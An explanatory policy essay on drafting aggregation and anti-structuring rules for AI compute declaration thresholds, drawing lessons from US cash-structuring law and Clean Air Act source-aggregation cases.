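# Anti-structuring and aggregation rules for AI compute declaration thresholds

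## What a compute declaration is and why thresholds get split

A compute declaration is a report in which the holder of AI computing power tells an authority how much it has and where the hardware is. Under a treaty, firms would normally report to their own government, which would report to an international body. Holders must report only if their computing power exceeds a set amount, called the declaration threshold. The threshold spares universities, small firms and hobbyists the paperwork and lets inspectors concentrate on large installations. However, an owner who would rather not report can easily avoid it by splitting the same computing power into pieces that each fall below the threshold.

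Declarations are an old tool of arms control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties supplied inventories of their capital ships, and the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic arms. A battleship can't be divided between two ports and still function, but chips in two buildings can, with the right software, work on one job. A compute treaty therefore needs an aggregation rule, which the naval treaty did not. This rule adds separate pieces together before comparing them with the threshold, whatever the motive for separating them.

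### The units

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic in AI models, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Training produces a model by using the chips to process a body of data and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model is called inference, and each use takes far less computing than training.

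One multiplication or addition of this kind is a floating-point operation. FLOP is the number of these operations a computation performs, while FLOP/s is the number that hardware can perform per second. The difference is like that between distance and speed. Confusing the two is the most common mistake in the subject, partly because many writers use "FLOPS" for both.

Chips differ in speed, so drafters measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents instead of counting an old chip and a new one alike. The H100, a data-centre chip made by NVIDIA, performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip with twice that rate counts as two H100-equivalents.

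US export controls use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so a raw count would flatter them when they do coarser work. A chip that manages twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16 has the same TPP either way. For the H100 the sum is 989 × 16, or about 15,824. (Sixteen H100s together have a speed of 15,824 trillion operations per second. The figures match only because 16 is the bit length in one sum and the number of chips in the other.)

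### Why computing power

A government worried about dangerous AI would rather regulate what a model can do. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt the development of superintelligence, say they would prefer that too. They use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, but the computing power a run will use can be estimated in advance.

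Compute declarations are also practical, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few factories can make. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. He also argues that governments would need much the same monitoring whether they meant to stop AI development, slow it or only steer it, so the case for knowing where the chips are doesn't depend on wanting a halt. That case is weaker for governments content to rely on liability law or on companies' reports on their own safety practices.

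However, a fixed threshold on training compute becomes a worse proxy for ability over time. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and the estimates Barnett collects range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. After one year, a developer could therefore reach the same ability with a third of the compute at the low estimate, or a sixtieth at the high one. Extra compute at inference can also make a finished model more capable, and a training threshold doesn't count it. Both problems are reasons to revise the threshold regularly, but drafters would still need a rule for adding up compute that has been split, wherever the threshold is set.

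### Hardware held and operations used

Proposals set two kinds of threshold, and a clause written for one won't work for the other without changes.

A hardware threshold applies to capacity, measured in H100-equivalents or TPP. It covers idle chips as well as those in use, and an inspector can in principle check it by counting the chips in a building. A training threshold applies to the operations used in one training run, measured in FLOP. Counting chips can't establish that figure, because it also depends on how long they ran and what they ran. The authority has to rely on an estimate before the run and on records or monitoring afterwards.

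The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would require declarations of both hardware and training runs. States would have to place any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility and record the location, type, quantity and connections of its chips in a register, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts and obtain approval for it. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. Because this last figure is a ban rather than a declaration threshold, splitting a run to get under it means carrying out prohibited training in parts, whereas splitting to get under a declaration threshold conceals something that may be lawful.

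Under the draft, the authority would count operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or as the raw total in the developer's format, whichever is higher, so developers can't reduce the total by switching formats.

### What sixteen chips can do

Scher and colleagues connect the two kinds of threshold by arguing that if unmonitored hardware stays small enough, an illegally large training run on it would take too long to be feasible. This is easy to check, because a run's duration is the number of operations divided by the hardware's actual rate. That rate is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and 40% is a reasonable figure for this fraction, called utilisation.

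Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization perform 16 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^15, operations a second. They would need about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years, to reach 10^24 operations, so the claim holds for a single site.

The hardware threshold offers no protection at the lower training threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The same sixteen chips reach it in about 18 days. (Scher and colleagues say around a week, which is right for chips running at full rated speed.) A sub-threshold site, meaning one with too little compute to require declaration, can therefore carry out a reportable training run by itself in under three weeks, and the authority would depend on the developer to report it.

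A per-site limit does not restrict compute much without a rule for adding sites together. Ten sites with sixteen H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in half a year if they coordinated without loss, compared with five years for a single site. Real sites would lose something in coordination, but even with half the work wasted they would need only one year. They would take as long as a single site only if nine tenths of the work were wasted. At the 2025 prices Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the chips for all ten sites would cost around $5 million, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a company or a government.

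Five years also overestimates the time the single site needs, because algorithms improve. At the low end of Barnett's range, the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an owner who waits two years before starting needs only a ninth of the operations and finishes about two and a half years from now instead of five. Scher and colleagues want restrictions on AI research partly for this reason.

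The drafter could lower the threshold instead. Barnett lists this as a possible response, but observes that it would make tracking harder and more intrusive. To restore the five years against ten cooperating sites, the limit would have to fall to 1.6 H100-equivalents per site, roughly $50,000 worth of chips, which would bring in small laboratories and many workstations. With twenty sites, the limit would have to be half that. A lower threshold puts the burden on everyone, rather than on the one operator whose sites would be added up.

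### Place, owner and time

An owner can divide compute in three ways. Suppose the threshold is 16 H100-equivalents and one firm controls 160.

It can split by place, with sixteen chips in each of ten buildings. It can split by legal owner, with all 160 chips in one hall but ten companies owning sixteen each, while the same person decides what all of them do. Or it can split by time. For training, it can divide the work into a series of runs that each stay below the training threshold. For hardware, it can spread out purchases or periods of use so that no single transaction or reporting date shows the full amount.

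Each method of splitting needs a different remedy. A rule that totals everything in one building catches the ten companies in the hall but misses the ten buildings. A rule that totals everything one company owns does the reverse. Neither catches the series of training runs. That takes a look-back window, a period over which the rule adds together separate runs or acquisitions. An owner can also combine these methods of splitting.

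Splitting training between sites used to be much harder technically, because chips training one model had to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. It has become easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods in which sites exchange data far less often, and reports that developers had already trained several leading models by combining data centres. The paper distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates distant sites, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute computing power and no central body is in charge. The coordinating organisation is the obvious party to declare a distributed training run, but a fully decentralised project might have no such party. No project was fully decentralised when the paper was written, and the models that volunteers had trained performed worse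 than others of similar size.

### Structuring and ordinary dispersion

When compute is spread across several sites, the reasons are usually practical. The largest training runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, which Kryś and colleagues compare to the supply of around 80,000 households, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. It is so hard to get that much power, and the permits to use it, at one location that companies build several smaller data centres instead. Cloud providers also put sites near their customers to shorten response times, and keep spare capacity elsewhere in case one site fails. Separate ownership can also have nothing to do with avoiding thresholds, since firms set up subsidiaries for tax, financing and local law.

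Structuring means deliberately dividing something into smaller pieces to stay below a reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues use the word for breaking up a training run to avoid government oversight. They think the newer methods make this much more feasible, but are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. That degree of worry seems right, because there is no compute treaty yet and so nobody can measure how often owners would evade one.

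An inspector looking at ten sites of sixteen chips can't tell from the hardware whether the owner split them up to avoid declaring or for some other reason. The capacity and the possible training run are the same either way. A rule that depends on intention will miss a firm that spread out to get electricity and could link its sites next year, while a rule that ignores intention will make that firm file declarations although it has done nothing suspicious. Much of the drafting problem is deciding which mistake is worse. For a declaration, over-counting is usually the less harmful one, because the filer only has to do some paperwork and give up some confidentiality.

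### Where international talks stand

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force requires states to declare AI computing power above a set threshold. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for such a treaty, have been discussing other subjects.

In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Those talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House did announce an incident channel and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI. It remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree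 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The November round, in Shenzhen, went a little further. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent, speaking before the meeting, expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same interview covered chips only as something Washington restricts by itself, through export licences and new limits on Chinese firms' renting of computing power abroad. None of this obliges either government to tell the other how many chips it has. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the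 G20 summit in Miami.

### The drafter's decisions

Anyone drafting a declaration clause has to settle the following questions in roughly this order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. The legal technique. The clause can add pieces together regardless of motive, or it can contain an anti-avoidance clause, which disregards an arrangement because its purpose was to escape the obligation. It can also do both.
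2. What counts as one site. Two halls behind one fence are an easy case. Two campuses an hour apart with a fast connection between them are not.
3. Whose compute it is. Legal title, day-to-day operation and beneficial control, the real power to decide how chips are used, can belong to three different parties.
4. The counting unit, that is, whether the total compared with the threshold belongs to a facility, an owner or a controller.
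5. The period over which to add up acquisitions, uses and training runs.
6. The wording itself, which has to give a definite answer for rented chips, joint ventures and other awkward cases.
7. How an inspectorate would find compute that someone has split and not declared, and what it could do if that someone were the government making the declaration.

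## Choosing between a counting rule and an offence of splitting, with currency reporting as the test case

A drafter first has to choose between two legal techniques, a counting rule and an offence of splitting. US law on cash reporting is a good test case because it has applied both to the same conduct for decades.

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Congress set up this system in the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 to help investigators trace criminal money, but many customers avoided reports by splitting their transactions. An aggregation rule now requires banks to add up a customer's transactions, and a separate criminal offence punishes customers who split them to avoid a report, along with anyone who helps.

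### How the rule and the offence work

The aggregation rule takes up two short paragraphs of regulation. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they bring in, or take out, more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank. Cash in and cash out are totalled separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $6,000 withdrawal don't trigger a report. Deposits made at night, at a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day.

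The words "by or on behalf of any person" cover more than deposits into a person's own account. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the reporting system, gives the example of a man who pays $5,000 in cash into his own account and later that day pays $6,000 into his employer's. A bank aware of both deposits knows that the same person deposited $11,000 and must report it. The bank must also add up deposits that several people make on behalf of one person.

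The rule depends on what the bank knows, but its text doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the bank's. Under the version for casinos, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, a casino knows of the separate transactions if any employee or officer learns of them on the job, including by examining the casino's books and logs. If one employee noticed both payments, the casino can't plead that the cashier who took the second was unaware of the first.

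The offence is in the U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It forbids anyone to structure a transaction, or attempt or help to do so, for the purpose of evading the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another federal law or if the splitting was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The aggregation rule covers a single business day, but the section has no such time limit. The regulatory definition, which FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) restates, covers transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days and "in any manner". Structuring is an offence even if the money is lawful.

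### Two deposits of $6,000

Suppose a customer with $12,000 in cash makes two deposits of $6,000. The results depend on where, when and why.

| The two deposits | Must a bank report $12,000? | Offence if the purpose was to avoid the report? | Offence otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank, same business day | Yes, if it knows of both | Yes | No |
| Same bank, Saturday and the following Monday | Yes, if it knows of both | Yes | No |
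| Same bank, Monday and Tuesday | No | Yes | No |
| Two banks, same day | No | Yes | No |

The Treasury gets a report on the same-day deposits without anyone having to consider the customer's purpose, but it gets no report on the Monday and Tuesday deposits, even when that purpose is obvious. A longer window would catch these deposits, but it would also catch other customers. If the rule added up a whole week's deposits, a shop that banks $2,500 of takings every weekday would reach $12,500 and need a report every week.

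A longer window doesn't catch the deposits split between the two banks, because neither bank has a record of more than $6,000. Only someone who could see both banks' records could add up the deposits.

The offence covers all four arrangements, but only if a prosecutor can prove the purpose. A successful prosecution punishes the customer after the event, whereas the aggregation rule produces a report at the time. The timing matters for compute because a declaration is meant to tell the authority where the chips are while it can still act.

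### What the government must prove

Before 1986, splitting was not an offence in its own right. Prosecutors relied on general laws against concealing facts from a federal agency, and courts disagreed about whether these applied to customers, who had no duty to report. Congress created the structuring offence in 1986 to settle the matter. A Senate report from that year gives the example of someone who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cheques, at two banks or on two days. This would be an offence if the person meant to keep the banks from reporting, but not if the person did it for any other reason. Both the majority and the dissent discuss the report in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994).

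Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from playing blackjack, and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank sells and guarantees, without a report. He then went to several banks and bought cheques for less than $10,000 each. At some banks he and his wife asked for two cheques, one for each of them, but cancelled when the bank applied the aggregation rule and said it would have to report the purchase. The rule missed the $76,000 in cheques he ended up with, because each came from a different bank.

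Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to avoid it. But the penalty clause at the time applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the government also had to prove he knew splitting was illegal, and reversed his conviction.

Writing for the majority, Justice Ginsburg argued that people can split cash transactions without doing anything obviously wrong. A small trader might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, because she thinks reports make a tax audit more likely. Others might fear that a report will attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg also noted that taxpayers lawfully gave $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day to stay within a yearly limit on untaxed gifts.

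Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that tax was a poor comparison. Tax law is full of thresholds, and people are expected to arrange their affairs around them. A reporting rule exists only to obtain information, so evading the report defeats its whole purpose. His argument seems the better one for compute declarations, which also exist to obtain information. It doesn't follow that every evader deserves prison, and the majority's examples are still a fair warning about who else the offence might affect.

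Blackmun also predicted that prosecutions would become difficult or impossible, but the majority thought juries could infer the necessary knowledge from a defendant's behaviour. Blackmun's prediction was closer in the short run. According to *2033. Structuring*, a section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, the government had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew splitting was illegal. The ruling also applied to past cases, and people already convicted began petitioning the courts.

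Congress changed the statute within nine months. From 23 September 1994, the structuring offence had its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". The government now has to prove that a person split transactions, knew that banks must report cash above $10,000 and intended to evade the report. It no longer has to prove that the person knew splitting was a crime.

The amendment left the small trader at risk of prosecution. At the Supreme Court hearing, the government had accepted that she could be prosecuted on its reading of the law. Blackmun doubted this, because someone with real business reasons for frequent deposits isn't splitting them to evade the report. But his reasoning protects only a trader who wasn't thinking about the report. If she kept her deposits under $10,000 to avoid it, the offence applies whether she feared an audit, a burglar or her former husband.

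### Seizures from people with lawful income

The offence had its widest effect through civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property linked to a violation without charging the owner with a crime. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this power to seize bank accounts. The Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) audited these seizures in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017).

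The auditors drew a random sample of 306 investigations from the 431 in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had made civil seizures of assets, mainly for structuring. They dropped five that didn't fit the criteria and couldn't determine the source of the money in another 23. In 252 of the remaining 278, or 91%, they found no sign that the money came from crime or had been used for it. Most of these cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. The IRS had established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the owners forfeited $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

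The 91% is a share of seizures, so it doesn't show that nine in ten people who split cash earned it lawfully. Criminals may be better at hiding the pattern, and the IRS may have preferred easy cases. TIGTA itself suggests something like this. Some federal prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures followed by a negotiated settlement, and only one of the 252 owners pursued the case until a judge decided it. The agencies involved also stood to gain money, since state and local police could receive up to 80% of what an owner forfeited in an investigation they joined.

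Most of these people had not misunderstood the law. TIGTA read records of 229 interviews with owners, and in 141 of them the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted deliberately keeping theirs below $10,000. In 54, however, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that restricted how much cash the business could handle. In 43 of those cases, the auditors found no evidence that the IRS had considered the explanation.

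The IRS generally acted on the pattern of transactions and asked about their purpose afterwards. TIGTA examined seizure documents from 235 investigations, and only six contained evidence from an interview with the owner before the seizure. Investigators cited transactions of between $9,000 and $10,000 in 209 of the investigations. But 68 also showed some transactions above $10,000, which someone determined to avoid reports would be unlikely to make. In 87 cases the customer had split cash within a single day but the bank had reported the total anyway, so the Treasury already had the information for those days and the seizure could serve only as punishment.

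On 17 October 2014, the IRS adopted a policy of no longer seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional and a senior official approved. Investigations with civil seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and dropped to 22 in 2015. TIGTA agreed with the IRS that the earlier seizures were legal, but objected that the IRS manual described forfeiture as a way to break up criminal enterprises, while the agency was mostly using it on people with no other offence. By the time of the audit, the IRS had sent about 1,861 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back and had received 454 petitions.

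Congress then wrote a similar limit into the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime. The agency must try to notify owners within 30 days, and an owner who asks in time can get a prompt court hearing. The Act restricts only IRS seizures and leaves the offence unchanged, so a person who splits lawful cash to avoid the report still risks up to five years in prison.

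### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Besides cash reports, banks file suspicious activity reports on customers they think may be breaking the law. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators announced that one or more transactions close to $10,000 are not enough to require such a report. The bank must also have some reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the cash report. This guidance did not change banks' legal duties. *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that John Hurley, a Treasury under secretary, had called the time and money spent on reporting legitimate businesses for structuring inefficient and unnecessary.

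The general threshold was still $10,000 in the regulations of August 2026. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 15 September that his department was considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report, taking into account how long a bank had known the customer.

Near the Mexican border, the Treasury has instead lowered the reporting threshold. The U.S. Code lets it order extra reporting in a particular area when it has reasonable grounds to think this is necessary to prevent evasion. It used such an order to make some money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, report cash transactions from as little as $200. PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware* describes a later order that raised the threshold to $1,000. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*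 (Blankenship, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Treasury was applying the $1,000 threshold to certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico.

A compute authority could use a similar power. If it suspected splitting in one region or among one kind of operator, it could lower the declaration threshold only for that region or group, for a fixed time. Owners could still split their compute to stay below the new threshold, but they would need more pieces.

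### What carries over to compute

A compute treaty can avoid part of the difficulty with cash reporting, because it can require the party that splits its compute to count it too. The Bank Secrecy Act allowed the Treasury to require reports from customers as well as banks, but the Treasury required them only from banks. Blackmun pointed out in Ratzlaf that this was why knowledge of the law became such a problem. When a person who has to report fails to, knowing about the duty amounts to knowing that the failure is illegal.

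If a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents applies to everything a company holds, a firm with 16 in each of ten buildings knows it is over the threshold. If it doesn't declare, it breaks the rule, and the authority doesn't have to prove why the firm uses ten buildings. The aggregation rule is therefore enough to catch splitting, whereas cash law needs a separate offence.

The two-bank problem returns if no single party sees all the pieces. A company might hold 12 H100-equivalents in each of two countries, for a total of 24, while each government sees only the 12 on its own territory. The clause would have to make the company add up its compute worldwide, and someone would have to be able to compare the two governments' information. If ten separate companies own the chips, each may honestly count only its own, so checking the total depends on outsiders who deal with several of them, such as cloud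 providers. A compute clause could partly remedy this by following the casino regulation and treating a company as knowing whatever its staff know and its records show. A parent company could then not claim ignorance because its head office had never added up the total.

An aggregation rule can only add up pieces that share a connection its drafters listed, such as a common owner or a common site, so anyone can read the list and look for a connection that isn't on it. A test based on purpose has no such list and can reach arrangements that nobody foresaw. The test doesn't have to be criminal. Under an anti-avoidance clause, an owner whose purpose the authority misjudged would have to file an unnecessary declaration but wouldn't lose the business's bank account.

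Purpose will probably be easier to prove against a company than against a shopkeeper, since companies keep planning documents and compare sites before they build. A company's purposes will also be more mixed. For example, it may choose ten small sites because electricity is available there and also be pleased that none of them needs declaring. Section 5324 requires a "purpose of evading" without specifying whether evasion has to be the only purpose. A compute clause should specify whether evasion must be the main purpose or just one of several.

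The clause should also state exactly what the owner had to know. One adverb in the American penalty clause caused the government to drop many prosecutions, even with a single supreme court to interpret it. Each treaty party would write the offence into its own law, and a word like "wilfully" could mean something different in each country.

Holding chips near the threshold will be weak evidence of deliberate splitting. H100s commonly come in servers of eight, so a laboratory with two servers has exactly sixteen, the largest holding that the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared. Many owners will hold exactly that number simply because they bought two servers. An authority that treated this as proof of splitting would repeat the IRS's mistake. It should ask the owner for an explanation before imposing any sanction. The IRS said it often seized first because the money might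 otherwise disappear, but an owner can't move racks of chips as fast as a bank balance.

These considerations favour making the aggregation rule the main instrument and keeping any criminal offence narrow. The offence could cover only owners who lie to the authority, or who refuse to declare after it has told them in writing that their sites count together. The notice would settle what the owner knew, the question that divided the Supreme Court, and would give a firm that had spread its sites out to get electricity a chance to comply. The disadvantage is that an owner who deliberately split its sites but hadn't lied would face no criminal penalty until the authority found the sites and sent the notice.

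## Deciding what counts as one site, with the US Clean Air Act test

A rule that adds up all the chips at one site must define "site". US air-pollution law has used a definition since 1980, and companies, regulators and courts have argued over most of its wording.

The definition matters because an owner's duties begin at a set tonnage. Under the Clean Air Act, a source that could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant in a year generally counts as "major" and needs an operating permit. Large new sources also need a permit before construction, at a threshold that depends on local air quality. In an area with serious smog, the threshold is 50 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. The owner must then match the lowest emission rate achieved with that kind of equipment, whatever the cost, offset the pollution with cuts elsewhere in the region, and go through a public process.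 Two neighbouring plants that emit 30 tons each face these requirements only if the regulator counts them as one source.

### The three-part test

Federal permit rules treat several polluting activities as one source if they belong to the same industrial grouping, are on contiguous or adjacent properties, and are controlled by the same person or by persons under common control. If they fail any of these conditions, the regulator counts them separately.

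The test goes back to *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to define its terms so that a whole plant could count as a unit. The judges suggested proximity and ownership as criteria, and wanted firms to have clear notice of what EPA would count. In 1980 EPA decided that those two criteria alone would lump together activities people ordinarily regard as separate, so it added a third criterion, industrial grouping, which is the first two digits of a government code for types of business. A brewery and a paint factory on one owner's land have different codes, so they count as two sources.

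EPA also considered asking whether the activities worked together, but rejected the idea as "highly subjective" and likely to involve its staff in endless detailed analysis. It later started asking that question, which led to *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA* (2012), the ruling that recounts this history. The Sixth Circuit, which decided the case, is the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states.

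### Adjacent or merely connected

EPA started using function again to decide whether two properties were adjacent. The court listed letters in which the agency had grouped facilities as one site. One pair was 1.8 miles apart and connected by a pipeline, and another was a pump station and production works 21.5 miles apart on opposite sides of a lake. In 1999 EPA refused to rule out grouping a mine and a plant at least 35 miles apart. But it treated two gas terminals 0.9 miles apart as separate because their operations were unrelated.

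Summit Petroleum owned a plant that removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, about a hundred wells that supplied it, and the underground pipelines between them. The wells were between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, and Summit didn't own the land in between. The plant alone could emit just under 100 tons a year, and adding any single well took the total past 100. EPA counted everything as one source, reasoning that the plant and wells depended on each other and together made one product.

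The Sixth Circuit overturned this by two votes to one. The majority held that "adjacent" refers to physical distance. How close two activities must be may depend on the context, but their purpose doesn't affect whether they are adjacent. The judges also accepted a warning from the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, that pipelines connect nearly all oil and gas facilities, so a test based on function could treat sites across the country as one. They also noted that EPA had taken nearly five years and at least 25 conference calls to reach its decision, the burden it had hoped to avoid in 1980.

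Judge Moore replied in dissent that EPA had considered function only to decide how close facilities had to be to count as adjacent, and that a dedicated pipeline was itself a physical connection. She had a good point about how the operation worked, but the majority was right that "adjacent" refers to physical location, even though EPA wanted the rule to cover connected operations.

The ruling bound EPA only in the Sixth Circuit's four states. EPA told its regional offices to follow it there and keep the old policy everywhere else. An industry group challenged this instruction, and in 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck it down because EPA's own regulations required it to treat all regions alike. The law firm Holland & Knight (2014) notes that the court accepted the argument that firms outside the four states suffered a competitive disadvantage. EPA proposed changing those regulations. Taft's *D.C.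 Circuit Affirms Regional Circuit Interpretations of Clean Air Act Only Bind EPA in That Regional Circuit* reports that the same court later accepted that a regional decision binds EPA only in its own region.

EPA defined "adjacent" for oil and gas sites by regulation in *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units in the Oil and Natural Gas Sector* (2016). Sites more than a quarter of a mile apart never count as one. Sites within that distance count as one only if they share equipment needed to process or store the oil or gas, such as tanks. Two wells that only feed the same pipeline remain separate. EPA first proposed combining all sites within a quarter of a mile, but changed this after several states explained that they used the distance only as an outer limit.

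EPA also decided against "daisy chaining", which means joining a series of sites in which each is close to the next but the last is far from the first. In its example, site A has storage tanks, and a new well, B, lies within a quarter of a mile and uses them, so A and B are one source. Well C is close to B but too far from A, so it stays separate even if it sends its output to A's tanks. A later well, D, is close to A and uses the tanks, so it joins A and B. Only sites within a quarter of a mile of the site with the shared equipment can join. EPA feared that daisy chaining would create sources stretching over many miles and several permitting authorities without making the air cleaner.

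For other industries, EPA's 2019 guidance interprets "adjacent" based on physical proximity alone. That guidance remains in effect, according to another law firm's note, Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*.

### Control and support

EPA has also narrowed the meaning of control. It used to consider many signs of influence, including contracts that made one plant dependent on another. In April 2018 it replied to Pennsylvania's regulator about Meadowbrook Energy, a company that planned to process gas from a neighbouring landfill. EPA wrote that one company controls another for this purpose only if it can dictate decisions that affect whether air-pollution rules apply to the other company or whether that company complies with them. Buying all of a neighbour's gas doesn't give a company that power.

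This narrower test is fair to permit holders, who would otherwise be responsible for emissions they can't reduce. But two companies can run what is effectively one plant under a long exclusive contract and still count as separate sites. The same can happen under EPA's greenhouse gas program, which only requires large emitters to report their emissions. EPA's help page *What is the definition of facility as it relates to mines* explains that a coal mine and a separately owned plant using the mine's methane are two facilities if neither controls the other.

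The industrial grouping condition has an exception for support facilities. A plant that mainly serves another takes that plant's industry code, so a power station that only powers a factory is classed in the factory's industry. This meets only one of the three conditions, and the regulator still has to find that the two are adjacent and under common control.

### A data centre and its power plant

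All three elements are now in dispute in San Antonio, Texas. In July 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), Sierra Club and Public Citizen gave notice that they would sue Vantage Data Centers and VoltaGrid, a power company. They say Vantage couldn't get a grid connection for two campuses and partnered with VoltaGrid to build gas plants there. Texas issued separate minor-source permits for each data centre's backup diesel generators and for each gas plant. The limits for one campus, on Omicron Drive, were as follows.

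| Tons a year | Diesel generators | Gas plant | Together | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 99.8 | 49.97 | 149.77 | 50 |
| Carbon monoxide | 22.62 | 215.14 | 237.76 | 250 |

The gas plant's limit for nitrogen oxides is 0.03 tons below the 50-ton threshold. The generators' limit is almost double that threshold, but Texas first permitted them in February 2024, when the threshold was still 100 tons. It fell that July, after EPA had classified the area's smog as serious. The groups expect the companies to argue that the older threshold applies. If the gas plant and generators are one source, their combined limits exceed both thresholds.

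Counting them together makes no difference for carbon monoxide, because the total is still below 250 tons. It may not be necessary for volatile organic compounds, which also have a 50-ton threshold. The gas plant's permit allows 24.29 tons of these compounds but lists 31.54 tons of formaldehyde, which is one of them. The groups say VoltaGrid left the formaldehyde out of the total. If so, the gas plant alone would reach about 56 tons.

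Adjacency should be easy to prove, since each gas plant stands on its data centre's campus. The groups argue that the gas plants are support facilities because they do nothing but power the data centres. Control looks harder to prove. Under the reading EPA adopted for Meadowbrook, the groups would probably have to show that one company can dictate decisions affecting the other's compliance, and a partnership to supply electricity may not go that far. But a court doesn't have to adopt EPA's reading.

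The groups filed their suit on 21 September, according to Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio* (2026). In *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale says that whether a data centre and its dedicated gas plant are one source is a novel question. The answer would matter well beyond San Antonio, because developers are building at least 74 such plants for American data centres, according to Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Take Legal Action Against Illegal Data Center and Power Plant Projects*.

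EPA has been helping developers stay below the thresholds. Its web page for data centres includes advice on how to keep nearby sites under common control from being counted together, as the law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025). In July 2026 the agency announced that its acid rain programme doesn't cover power plants with no connection to the grid. Its example was a 500-megawatt plant serving only a neighbouring data centre owned by another company. The environmental law group Earthjustice replied in its *Letter to EPA on Acid Rain Program and Islanded Power Generation Facilities* that such a plant would meet EPA's own test for a support facility. The announcement covers only the acid rain programme, so it doesn't settle the question in San Antonio.

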